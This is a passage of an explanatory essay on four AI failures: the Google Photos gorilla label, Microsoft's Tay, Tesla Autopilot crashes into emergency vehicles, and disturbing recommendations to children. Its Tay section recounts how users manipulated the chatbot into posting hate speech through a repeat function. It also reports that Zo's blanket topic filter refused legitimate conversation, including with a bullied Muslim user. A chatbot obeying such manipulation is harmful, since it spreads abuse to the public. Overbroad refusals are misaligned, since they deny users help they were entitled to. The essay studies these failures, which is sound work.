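# Four well-known AI failures: Google's photo labels, Microsoft's Tay, Tesla Autopilot crashes, and YouTube and TikTok recommendations to children

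## The four cases and the evidence for them

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often cite four failures of systems already in public use, though the evidence about them is very uneven. Google's photo app labelled two Black people as gorillas. Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages on Twitter. Tesla cars ran into parked fire engines and police cars while the Teslas' driver-assistance system was steering. YouTube, and later TikTok, recommended disturbing videos to children. Tay, the photo label and YouTube's children's app are among the first sixteen entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases of AI systems causing or nearly causing harm.

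### The cases in brief

Google released its Photos app in May 2015. The app sorted a user's pictures by what they showed, so a search for "dog" found pictures of dogs. Soon afterwards Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in Brooklyn, found pictures of himself and a Black friend in an album titled "Gorillas" and posted screenshots on Twitter. Google apologised and blocked the label. The label insulted the two people directly and Black people in general, since the word echoes centuries of racist abuse. The exact date is unclear, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 16* lists both June 3 and June 29, 2015. According to press reports, Alciné posted on a Sunday, which fits the end of June better than June 3, a Wednesday.

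Microsoft launched its chatbot Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, and expected it to improve by talking with them. Within 24 hours Tay had posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, including Holocaust denial, and Microsoft took it offline (AI Incident Database, *Incident 6*).

The Tesla case is a series of crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's name for traffic-aware cruise control and Autosteer used together. Autopilot is a Level 2 driver assistance system, which means it steers, accelerates and brakes while a human must supervise at all times. On January 22, 2018, a Model S with Autopilot on was following another vehicle in the carpool lane of a freeway in Culver City, California. The vehicle ahead changed lanes, revealing a fire truck stopped diagonally across the lane with its emergency lights on. The Tesla accelerated and hit the truck at about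 31 miles per hour. Nobody reported an injury, according to *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents for the US government. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, listed sixteen collisions at emergency and road-works scenes between January 2018 and January 2022, with fifteen injuries and one death, in *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022).

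The YouTube and TikTok case has no single date. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1* places its start in May 2015, the year parents petitioned Google to withdraw the YouTube Kids app over profanity and sexual material. In 2017 journalists described thousands of YouTube videos that imitated popular cartoons but contained frightening scenes; one copy of *Paw Patrol* had "suicide" in its title. Complaints about TikTok concern videos on self-harm and eating disorders, and involve older children, mostly teenagers. The minors at risk are not named in any public record, and nobody has counted them.

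### Some terms

A **classifier** is a program that assigns an input, such as a photo, to one of a set of labels by scoring each label. An e-mail spam filter, for example, scores each message and sends those above a set threshold to the junk folder. The scores depend on the **training data**, the examples from which a system learns. A spam filter learns from messages that people have already sorted into junk and genuine mail. If almost none of those messages are in Polish, the filter's scores for genuine Polish messages may be little better than guesses. Two former Google employees described a similar gap to The New York Times, saying the company had trained its system on too few photos of Black people (*Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s*, 2023).

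Engineers train or tune a system to maximise some quantity, which is its **objective**. A route planner's objective might be the minutes saved on a journey. Designers often can't easily measure what they want, so they use a **proxy**, something measurable that stands in for it. Schools use exam marks as a proxy for learning, which works until pupils cram for the exam and forget the subject. A video service may use watch time as a proxy for how much people value what they watch. Tesla used force on the steering wheel as a proxy for a driver's attention, and crash data show the limits of that choice. In eleven of the collisions on NHTSA's list, all with detailed records, the car had registered hands on the wheel, yet no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact.

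**Distribution shift** is a difference between the situations engineers train and test a system on and those in which people use it. Someone who learned to drive in a dry summer faces such a shift on the first icy morning. Microsoft tested Tay in user studies before releasing it on Twitter, where some people deliberately tried to make it misbehave.

A **recommender** chooses and orders the items a user sees, such as the next song in a music app. On YouTube it fills the "up next" list. At the time of the early complaints, the next video started automatically unless the viewer picked another, which a three-year-old may well not do.

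Matching each case with one of these terms does not fully explain it. Annotators who classified early entries in the AI Incident Database used three similarly broad labels. "Specification" covered failures in which a system's behaviour departs from what its designers truly intended, typically because of a bad proxy. "Robustness" covered failures in which changed surroundings or inputs make a system unsafe, as in distribution shift. "Assurance" covered systems that people could not adequately monitor or control. The annotators gave Tay all three labels. They gave the photo error only "specification", which is doubtful if the former employees were right about the training data, and for YouTube Kids they entered "unknown/unclear".

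### Incidents and hazards

The AI Incident Database is modeled on aviation, where "incident" and "accident" have settled meanings. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but if it burns someone, it is an accident. In AI, "incident" also covers cases where someone is hurt, and the two main definitions differ on whether a fire that hurts no one would count.

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an AI incident as an event of "alleged harm or near harm" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. A system is implicated if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it, even if it was not the only cause or the main one. The harm need only be alleged. The database's editors do not judge whether each claim is true, so an entry is not a finding of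 fault.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to actual harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of several kinds of harm: damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An **AI hazard** is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not done so.

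A near miss therefore changes category from one scheme to the other. Suppose a factory robot swings dangerously until a worker cuts the power. Atherton and McGregor would record an incident, because only outside intervention prevented an injury. Under the OECD's definition it is a hazard. (If the robot had detected the fault and stopped itself, the database would normally leave it out, since the safeguard worked.)

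All four cases contain events that count as incidents under both definitions. The Culver City crash hurt nobody, but it damaged a car and a fire truck. Perset and Aranda count hate speech as a violation of rights and psychological harm as harm to health, so Tay, the photo label and frightening videos qualify. Research on recommenders is harder to classify. When a researcher poses as a thirteen-year-old and receives videos about self-harm, no child has watched them. The result is evidence of a hazard. Atherton and McGregor would file a study that reports only such a pattern as an "issue", their term for harm that has yet to occur or come to light. Lawsuits and news stories often don't distinguish such hazards from incidents.

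### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

A user's screenshot shows only one output, and it can be forged. It doesn't show how often the error occurs or why. Atherton and McGregor rank first-hand social-media posts last among the sources an editor may base a record on. Alciné's screenshots are stronger evidence than most because Google confirmed the error and apologised.

A company's admission against its own interest is strong evidence that something happened, and Atherton and McGregor rank company disclosures beside court filings as evidence of this kind. On causes and blame, a company has reasons to be selective. In its apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" and conceded "a critical oversight", but did not identify the weakness the attackers had used. Company figures need the same caution. After the Culver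 City findings, Tesla told Fortune (2019) that its quarterly data showed drivers were safer with Autopilot than without it. NHTSA later found large gaps in Tesla's knowledge of crashes. According to the regulator's account of its crash analysis, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla received data mostly when an airbag or a similar device had fired, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes.

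Journalists test these products from outside the company, and readers can often repeat their tests. For a 2023 article, The New York Times searched a collection of 44 images in the photo apps of Google, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Google's app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys. The test showed what the app did eight years after Google's apology, but not whether Google's technology could by then tell apes from people. The usual weakness of such tests is a small sample. In early 2018 the BBC found cartoon characters with guns on YouTube Kids, as the International Business Times UK reported in *YouTube Kids shows children disturbing videos including 'Mickey Mouse with guns'*. Weeks later, a search for "UFO" in the app brought up videos by the conspiracy theorist David Icke. In a statement printed by Fortune (2018), YouTube said the videos in question averaged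 just over 100 views on YouTube Kids. Few children may therefore have seen them, even though the filter failed.

An audit with test accounts does the same thing more systematically. Researchers create accounts, give them an age and a pattern of viewing, and record what the recommender shows. By running many accounts and changing one feature at a time, they can show that watching one kind of video for longer leads to more recommendations of that kind. The viewing is still scripted, though, and an audit can't measure how the videos affect a child.

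Crash investigations with vehicle data provide stronger evidence still, because the car's record does not depend on anyone's memory. The Culver City driver told investigators that he had set his cruise speed to 65 miles per hour, but the data showed 80. The investigators still depended on Tesla, which downloaded the data and supplied it to the NTSB on request, and no camera data were available. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. For 446, its staff worked from video, data recorders and logs where these existed. For the other 510, they relied mainly on Tesla's narratives and had video and logs for only some. They classed 131 of the 956 crashes as indeterminate.

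A court finding is the strongest evidence of who was responsible, because each side can demand documents and question the other's witnesses under oath. It is less useful for showing how the system failed, since a jury can hold a company partly liable without explaining which component failed. The vehicle's logs are a better source for that. A settlement without an admission does not prove what happened.

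The table sets out what exists for each case.

| Kind of evidence | Google Photos | Tay | Tesla crashes | Recommendations to children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's screenshot | Alciné's posts | Copies of Tay's public posts | Minor role | Examples from parents and reporters |
| Company statement | Apology | Apology | Safety statistics, recall filing | Apologies, announced changes |
| Journalists' test | 2018 and 2023 | None known | Minor role | Several, on YouTube Kids |
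| Audit with test accounts | None known | None known | Not applicable | YouTube and TikTok |
| Crash investigation with vehicle data | Not applicable | Not applicable | NTSB and NHTSA | Not applicable |
| Court finding | None known | None known | Yes | Yes |

The record of the photo error consists of screenshots and Google's apology, and the usual explanation comes from two unnamed former employees who spoke eight years later. Tay's words are not in dispute, because it published them, but why it produced them is much less certain.

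### In what sense the stakes were high

The Tesla crashes are the clearest case. Perset and Aranda reserve the term "serious AI incident" for events such as a death, grave harm to health or a serious violation of human rights, and the fatal crashes meet that standard. The Culver City crash does not, though the same sequence at full freeway speed could have killed someone. NHTSA counted 14 deaths in 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla on Autopilot struck something in its path. Those crashes include the collisions with emergency vehicles.

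The stakes in recommendations to children come from the viewers' age and number. One unpleasant cartoon probably does most children little lasting harm, but Perset and Aranda allow that small incidents can add up to a serious one. Critics of YouTube and TikTok make roughly this claim, which is much harder to prove than a collision.

Neither Tay nor the photo label physically injured anyone. What was at stake was the public degradation of a group, and some people would not call a wrong label in a photo album high-stakes at all. Google didn't use the app to decide anything about Alciné's job, credit or liberty, and it removed the label quickly. But Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, told The New York Times that a single mistake of this sort can have "massive social ramifications", and that among billions of users even a one-in-a-billion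 error will reach somebody. The technology is also used beyond photo albums. According to a person who worked at Google at the time, the company's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal testing, years after the Photos error, and Google fixed the fault before the product reached customers.

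## Google Photos: how people came to be labelled as gorillas

### What Alciné found and what Google removed

On the evening of June 28, 2015, Jacky Alciné was scrolling through his pictures in Google Photos. According to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), the app had correctly labelled his brother's graduation but had put a series of photos of him and a friend at a concert under "Gorillas". CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans* lists the other albums in the screenshot he posted, including airplanes, skyscrapers, bikes and cars, which the app had labelled correctly.

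Accounts of the album differ. In tweets reprinted in Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces*, Alciné wrote that the app did this only with photos of him and this one friend. Metz (2021), in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?*, describes a folder of more than 80 photos that Alciné had taken of a Black friend at a concert in Brooklyn nearly a year earlier. Either way, the pictures seem to come from a single concert. Because they share the same faces, clothes and light, the errors are not independent, and the size of the album doesn't show how often the app made this mistake.

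Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief architect of social products, replied on Twitter in under two hours and asked for permission to examine Alciné's account. He soon reported that the app should no longer create albums with that label. Searches for the word were mostly fixed, he wrote, but could still bring up photos in which the software had failed to detect a face. His wording suggests that the first fix suppressed the label only when the software detected a face. According to a 2015 news report in the AI Incident Database, that fix did not work, and Google then stopped giving the "gorilla" tag to any photo. WNYC reported that the solution came 14 hours after the complaint.

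Zunger also promised longer-term work on better recognition of dark-skinned faces and on a list of words that the software should treat with care in photos of people. Google never published a technical account of the cause.

### From a photo to an album

*Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013), written by a Google engineer, is the best guide to the technology. It describes the photo-labelling system that Google launched two years before the incident. The 2015 app probably used a system developed from that one, though Google has not confirmed this.

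A digital photo is a grid of numbers that record how much red, green and blue there is at each point. A neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose settings come from training, turns this grid into a shorter list of numbers called features. The features reflect things like textures and shapes, and no engineer picks them by hand. For each label, the network multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, *s*. A common way to turn the score into a number between 0 and 1 is the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of 4 becomes about 0.98.

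The software gives each photo a long list of labels with scores. *What Google sees in an image*, a November 2026 analysis by the search agency RESONEO, shows 100 labels from Google's current software for a picture of hiking boots in the snow, starting with "footwear" at 0.99 and "snow" at 0.98. Users don't want to see a hundred labels, so engineers set a threshold, as they do in a spam filter. Every photo whose "dog" score exceeds the threshold goes into the "dog" album.

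Google trained the 2013 system on about 5,000 images per label. The company started with some 2,000 labels, chosen mainly because they were popular with users of its social network, and launched with only the 1,100 that the system applied most precisely. This filter removed labels that were too often wrong, but it did not take into account how bad each error was. A "gorilla" label that was right 98 times in 100 would pass as easily as a "donkey" label with the same precision.

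### What may have caused the error

The explanation with the most direct support is that the training data included too few Black people. Two former employees who worked on the technology gave this explanation, though without figures. Alciné suspected the same thing at once and asked on Twitter what sample images Google had collected. Evidence from elsewhere in the industry makes the explanation plausible. Metz reports that in 2017 Deborah Raji, then working at the start-up Clarifai, looked through the faces used to train the company's software and found that more than 80 percent were of white people. Clarifai was also building a pornography filter, which was learning to treat Black people as pornographic because its examples of harmless pictures showed mostly white people and its pornographic examples did not.

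Bad training examples could cause the same kind of error as missing ones. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) examined LAION, a very large public collection of images and captions from the web, and found hateful depictions of Black people with the word "gorilla" in the accompanying text. Google had also mined the web for training images, as Rosenberg describes. Nobody has shown that pictures like these got into Google's "gorilla" examples, but if they did, the network learned the insult from them, and adding more ordinary photos of Black people would have reduced the problem without removing it.

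Zunger's remark about undetected faces suggests that the photos themselves may have contributed to the error. Dark skin in dim light gives software less contrast to work with. *True to Tone* (2026) measured the difference between people's true skin tone and the tone that software extracts from a photograph. On a standard scale, the median error rose from about 12 for the lightest of six groups to about 49 for the darkest. A better extraction method reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. Poor light at one concert would also explain why Alciné saw the label only on pictures with this friend, when he presumably had many other photos of himself in the app. But he never described the lighting, and the label may have depended mainly on the friend's face.

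Some categories look alike. Rosenberg reported that the 2013 system mistook a donkey for a dog and a banana slug for a snake, and thought a person might make the same errors. According to Colorlines' *ICYMI*, Zunger tweeted that until recently the software had confused white faces with dogs and seals. I see no reason to doubt him, but the comparison has limits.

"Seal" has not been used as a slur against white people, as "gorilla" has against Black people, so animal labels would have done unequal harm even if the error rates had been equal. Later measurements found that darker-skinned people receive such labels more often than others, which resemblance can't explain.

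Whatever caused the error, it reached the public because Google tested the feature too little. The former employees told The New York Times that Google had not asked enough employees to try it before release. In Kayser-Bril's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results*, Raji adds that development teams are overwhelmingly white and male, which makes such faults harder to notice in-house. A bigger trial would have helped only if the error was fairly common. If it affected one Black user in a thousand, a trial with 100 Black testers would have missed it about nine times in ten, and Google would have needed about 3,000 Black testers for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

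Several of these explanations may be true at once. Outsiders would need Google's training images and test records to tell how much each contributed.

### How certain should the app have been?

No classifier is free of errors, so engineers have to decide how certain it must be before the app shows a label. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the principle: choose whichever option has the lowest expected cost. Let *p* be the probability that a photo really shows a gorilla, C_wrong the cost of a wrong label and C_missing the cost of a missing one. Showing the label has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_wrong. Withholding it has an expected cost of *p* × C_missing. Showing it is the cheaper choice when

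*p* > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missing).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. This is also the default in scikit-learn, a popular programming library, though its *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that 0.5 is rarely the best choice when one mistake is worse than the other. If calling a person a gorilla is 10,000 times as bad as failing to find a picture of a gorilla, the threshold rises to 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999. Both ratios are illustrations, because Google has never published what weights, if any, it gave the two mistakes.

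Even a very strict threshold leaves errors in a service this large. If the app wrongly applied the label to one photo in a million, there would still be 1,000 insulting labels in a billion photos. Nearly half a billion people search in Google Photos every month, according to *Improved search in Google Photos* (Aspinall, 2024), so a billion photos is only about two for each of them.

The rule also works only if *p* is a true probability. A network may give a score of 0.9999 to photos that it gets wrong far more often than once in 10,000, especially photos of people who were rare in its training data. A higher threshold then protects those people least. Blocking the label avoids this problem because it does not depend on the score. The formula leads to the same result as C_wrong grows without limit, since the threshold approaches 1 and the app never shows the label.

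### Tests of the repair

In early 2018 Wired ran more than 40,000 images of animals through Google Photos. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", as New York Magazine's *Google Removed Gorillas From Search to Fix Racist Algorithm* (2018) reports. It did find baboons, gibbons and marmosets, as well as capuchin and colobus monkeys if the search left out the word "monkey". The software could evidently recognise these animals, and Google had blocked certain search words. A search for "black man" or "black woman" returned black-and-white photographs.

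Google confirmed to Wired that it had removed the terms because of the 2015 incident. Google Lens, which identifies objects through a phone's camera, also failed to recognise gorillas, but Google Assistant and Cloud Vision, the company's image-recognition service for businesses, named them correctly, according to The Guardian's *Google's solution to accidental algorithmic racism* (2018). MIT Technology Review's *Google Photos Still Has a Problem with Gorillas* (2018) took this difference as a sign that Google had removed the terms for public relations reasons.

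In a 2023 test by The New York Times, Google Photos also failed to find baboons and orangutans. A Google spokesman told the newspaper that the company had prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape, so the failures were unlikely to be chance, even though the test used only 44 pictures. The block had apparently expanded since 2018. The app still found lemurs, which are more distant relatives of humans.

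Apple's photo app behaved much the same way. It found lemurs but not most other primates, and a search for "gorilla" produced only pictures containing the word, such as a photo of a roll of Gorilla Tape. Apple declined to comment, so its reasons are unknown. Microsoft's OneDrive found no animals of any kind. In Amazon's app, a search for gorillas also returned a variety of other primates, and searches for other animals were just as imprecise.

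Neither test could measure how often Google's software would still mistake a person for an ape without the block. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist at Rice University, guessed in 2023 that Google and Apple could by then tell people from other primates but did not want to risk their reputations. When the reporters showed Lens a gorilla, it gave no name but displayed photos of other gorillas, which offers some support for his guess about the software's ability.

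Nobody seems to have published a comparable test since. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS* says the block was still in place nearly a decade after the incident, but describes no test. The search has also changed. In 2024 Google began to offer Ask Photos, a conversational search that uses its Gemini models, and in June 2025 it merged the older search into Ask Photos. Simple queries such as "dogs" now bring up results at once, while Gemini works on harder ones in the background. Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance* describes the feature as experimental. Since July 2026, Ask Photos users have been able to switch between Gemini's results and classic search on the results page (Mangalam, 2026, *Google Photos adds a quick toggle between AI and classic search*). A model that can interpret free descriptions need not depend on a fixed list of labels, so it is unclear whether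 the old block still works in Ask Photos.

### Similar errors in other products

Flickr, a photo-sharing site that Yahoo then owned, made a similar mistake in 2015. Its new automatic tags labelled a picture of a Black man "ape". The Guardian reports that Flickr apparently responded by deleting the word from its list of tags.

In April 2020 Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated systems, tested Google's Cloud Vision on pictures of people holding thermometers used during the coronavirus pandemic. The service labelled the thermometer "gun" in a dark-skinned person's hand and "electronic device" in a similar picture of a light-skinned person. The pictures also differed in other ways, so a second experiment using a single image gave stronger evidence. Adding a salmon-coloured overlay to the skin of a dark-skinned hand changed the label from "gun" to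 "monocular".

Google apologised and adjusted its confidence scores to make the "gun" label harder to trigger. The company said it had found thermometers and other objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones, and no evidence of systemic bias. Agathe Balayn, a researcher at Delft University of Technology who ran her own images through the service, told Kayser-Bril that the case might be an inaccuracy without a statistical bias. Her caution is fair, because it would take a large sample to show that dark-skinned people get the worse label more often, even if a handful of images can prove that skin colour changed one result.

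The same limit applies to a later test in Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*. An iPhone had filed pictures of Black people under "Animal". When Kayser-Bril tried cartoon characters, Apple's software gave that label only to the darker-skinned ones, and Google's labelled them "Mammal". However, a white colleague of his reported that her children had also been labelled "Animal". The "Mammal" result does show that blocking particular words is a narrow fix, since a system can still apply a similarly insulting label that nobody thought to block.

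Facebook's error came to light in September 2021. Facebook had asked viewers of a Daily Mail video of Black men in a confrontation with a white man whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates". Darci Groves, a former Facebook employee, posted a screenshot of the prompt. The video had been online for more than a year, according to Michigan Public's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021). Facebook apologised, switched off the whole topic-recommendation feature and said it was investigating the cause.

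### Measured differences by skin tone

Researchers have since measured error rates on other systems. The best-known study, *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial services that guess a person's sex from a photo. The services were wrong about 1 percent of the time for lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, Microsoft's error rate was about 21 percent and IBM's 35 percent, Metz reports. The study did not test photo labelling, but it showed that a system can be very accurate on average and still perform very poorly for one group.

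It also led the companies to update their systems, and a follow-up audit found substantially narrower gaps, especially for darker-skinned women, according to the summary in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). In the same audit, Raji and Buolamwini tested Amazon's service, which misidentified 31 percent of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Amazon objected that they had not used the service as intended.

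*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, describes a test closer to Alciné's case. The developers gave CLIP pictures of faces and a set of labels that included "animal", "chimpanzee", "gorilla" and "orangutan". CLIP assigned one of these four labels to 4.9 percent of the faces. The rate was about 14 percent for Black people and under 8 percent for every other racial group. Young people also received these labels unusually often, but the number fell drastically when the developers added "child" to the list. The choice of labels can therefore greatly affect how often such errors occur, even when the training data stays the same.

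In *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (2024), Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues ran a larger test at Meta. They took videos of more than 5,500 people in seven countries, cropped the faces, and had CLIP and a newer model, BLIP-2, classify them using 1,000 everyday labels plus "people" and "face". They counted a result as harmful if most of the top five labels were primates, pigs or cockroaches. On average across the models, results were harmful for 72.9 percent of people with the darkest skin and 21.6 percent of those with the lightest. For BLIP-2 alone, the figures were 44.5 and 6.7 percent.

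The models had very few human labels to choose from and the researchers applied no confidence threshold, so these percentages are not the error rates of any photo app. A threshold would have removed many of BLIP-2's harmful labels, because its confidence in them was low, but the larger versions of CLIP were more confident in theirs. The gap between groups matters more than the percentages, and BLIP-2 had a wider gap than CLIP even though it did better on standard tests. For 245 people, a model chose harmful labels in every one of their videos, so one badly lit recording is unlikely to explain the result.

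Research from 2026 suggests that the problem has not disappeared, though none of it repeats this test on the newest commercial models. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) used artificial videos in which figures of different skin colours made identical movements. Of three models that name the action in a video, the most accurate changed its answer most often when only the skin colour changed. According to the paper, such changes amount to bias only if they fall more heavily on particular skin colours. In *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation* (2026), a master's thesis by Mithila, Google's Gemma-3 model mistook an elderly man for an animal after Mithila rotated his portrait. This is weaker evidence, because it is a single picture and concerns the angle of the photo more than skin colour.

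### Was blocking the label a good repair?

Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, defended the block to The New York Times, saying that people seldom need to find a gorilla and that the harm of a wrong label is much greater than the benefit of finding one. Google gave the same reason in 2023. The block was a good emergency measure. Google put it in place within hours, users lost very little, and there is no known report of Google Photos giving a person that label again.

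Mitchell supported the removal "at least for a while", but it was still in place eight years later. New York Magazine called it a shoddy workaround and suspected that Google did not think a proper repair was worth the money. A writer for The Conversation accepted switching a function off as a short-term response, but argued that in the long run it makes the internet less useful and welcoming for people of colour. Deleting a word is also not an option in some products that use the same kind of software, such as Google's Nest security cameras, which have to tell people from animals.

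The evidence doesn't settle whether Google repaired the underlying technology, though critics sometimes say it never did. Google says it has diversified its image collections and worked with outside experts, and Cloud Vision could name gorillas in 2018. But recognising gorillas is easier than never mistaking people for them, and Google has let no outsider check how often its software makes that mistake. *Gender Shades* was possible because Microsoft and IBM sold services that anyone could test. An equivalent test of Google Photos would count, by skin tone, how often the software would label people as apes if the block were off.

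## Tay and later chatbots: how a chatbot comes to post hate speech

Google's photo app chose labels from a fixed list, so Google could withdraw one without losing much. A chatbot composes its own sentences, and nobody can list all the hateful ones in advance. Some users also enjoy making it misbehave. Microsoft's Tay is the standard example. Some parts of the usual account, in which Tay learned racism from Twitter in a day, are much better supported than others.

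### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft's research division and its Bing search team built Tay to study how software can hold a casual conversation. Tay wrote in the style of a teenage girl. Its Twitter profile described an AI with "zero chill" that got smarter as people talked to it, according to AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016). People could also chat with it on other messaging platforms and send it photos to comment on.

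Tay began tweeting on Wednesday, March 23, and signed off just after midnight with a message about humans needing sleep. eWeek reported that it posted more than 96,000 tweets. Gadget Hacks' *It Only Took Twitter 16 Hours to Make This Chatbot Racist* gives the duration as 16 hours, which works out to about 100 tweets a minute. Staff could not have read them all before they were posted, so any safeguard had to be automatic.

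Microsoft deleted the offensive posts, and although many survive as screenshots, nobody outside the company can now say what share of Tay's posts were offensive. A thousand offensive posts would have been about 1 percent of the total and more than enough to generate the news coverage.

Microsoft's explanation changed over two days. Its first statement, printed by Snopes (2016), linked the inappropriate replies to Tay's learning and to the way some people were talking to it. A spokesperson then blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On March 25 Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, gave the fullest account. Microsoft said the developers had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under various conditions before choosing Twitter to reach far more people. It said they had prepared for many kinds of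 abuse but had made a "critical oversight" by not preparing for this particular attack. Lee accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing it. He said engineers were working on the vulnerability but did not describe it, and Microsoft declined to give NPR (2016) details of Tay's algorithm.

Lee's mention of filtering is hard to reconcile with what reporters saw. NPR noted that developers usually teach chatbots not to repeat words such as "Hitler" or "genocide", and that Tay apparently had no such safeguard. Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* concluded that Tay had no word filter. Perhaps the filters covered other subjects, or checked the replies Tay composed but not the text it copied from users. The second explanation would fit an "oversight", but it is a guess.

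Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online on March 30 during testing. Tay got stuck in a loop, replying to itself and several other accounts, and posted a message several times a second telling someone to slow down and rest. Fortune (2016) reported that the posts flooded the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. A limit on how often Tay could post would have prevented this, whatever its users intended.

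### Repeating and learning

Tay came to post hateful text in two ways, which many retellings merge. The simpler way was for a user to tell Tay to repeat a phrase, which Tay would then post under its own name. This takes no machine learning, and the words came from the user. The evidence for this copying is strong, because the request and the copy appeared together in public threads. An article carried by Zeus News, based on a search through Tay's posts, found that many of the nastiest were copies of this kind.

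Business Insider reported that Tay had copied some of its offensive posts from users, but not all. The Guardian found a reply that Tay had apparently composed itself. When a user in an unremarkable conversation asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, whom it called the inventor of atheism.

A composed reply like this does not show that Twitter users had taught Tay anything that day. It could have come from material its developers supplied before the launch. Microsoft said on its website that it had built Tay from anonymised public data and from text by a staff that included comedians. The reply could also have come from the conversation itself, if the program assembled replies partly from words the user had just typed. A third possibility is that hostile messages from some users had permanently changed how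 Tay answered others, and only this one matches the popular story.

The main evidence for that third possibility is Microsoft's promise on its website, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, that chatting would make the experience "more personalized for you". This could mean that Tay adapted to each user separately, in which case one person's abuse need not have reached anyone else. Tay also posted inconsistently, attacking feminists and announcing that it loved feminism. That looks more like a program following each conversation than one that Twitter users had steadily pushed toward one view. However, Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* states as fact that Tay used people's responses to refine its conversational model, and Microsoft's first statement suggests the same.

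Microsoft could use its logs to determine whether Tay learned hate speech from its users or only repeated their words. If Tay learned it, hateful answers to harmless questions from new users should have become more common between the morning and the evening. Nobody seems to have published such a count. The answer affects how developers should fix a chatbot, because they can stop repetition by removing one function but need to check everything a bot learns from strangers.

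### XiaoIce and Zo

Microsoft had some reason to be confident in Tay, because its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce, launched in 2014, had about 40 million users. Lee called the experience with XiaoIce great. A Santa Clara University article comparing the two bots cites a New York Times report that people turned to XiaoIce when they had lost a job or had a broken heart. Lee presented Tay as a test of whether a similar bot would appeal to people in a very different culture.

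Censorship probably contributed to the different outcomes. Chinese platforms remove forbidden material, and people who provoke a bot into producing it take a greater risk than Americans do. Even so, the Financial Times reported that in 2017 the Chinese company Tencent removed XiaoIce from the messaging service QQ after the bot told users that its dream was to go to America. XiaoIce's good record in 2016 may therefore partly reflect what people had tried to make it say and what they were free to publicise.

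The setting differed too. Much of XiaoIce's conversation was private, so a user who coaxed out something foul was usually the only person who saw it. On Twitter, having an audience was much of the fun. But XiaoIce also answered people publicly on the Chinese network Weibo, so the settings differed only in degree.

XiaoIce had also been in use for almost two years, long enough for Microsoft to find and correct many faults, whereas Tay failed on the day it was released to the general public. If XiaoIce was less ready than Tay to repeat what users typed, that alone could explain much of the gap, without reference to culture. Microsoft never published the comparison, and the two bots differed in country, platform, age and perhaps design, so outsiders cannot tell which difference mattered most.

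Microsoft was far more cautious with Zo, Tay's American successor, which arrived on the messaging app Kik in December 2016. Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin, who chatted with Zo for more than a year, wrote in Quartz in 2018 that it broke off when she mentioned religion or the Middle East, whatever the context. It sympathised with a user who reported being bullied, but refused to discuss religion if the user said the bullying was for being Muslim, so a filter intended to prevent insults to Muslims treated a Muslim user worse.

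The filter also let some offensive replies through. In 2017, when a BuzzFeed News reporter asked Zo about healthcare, it replied that the Quran was very violent. Blocking sensitive words in users' messages does not stop the bot from raising a sensitive subject itself. Microsoft retired Zo in 2019.

### Why today's chatbots work differently

Chatbots now run on large language models, neural networks that produce text one short piece at a time. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next piece, given the text in front of it:

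P(next piece | operator's instructions, conversation so far, other text supplied).

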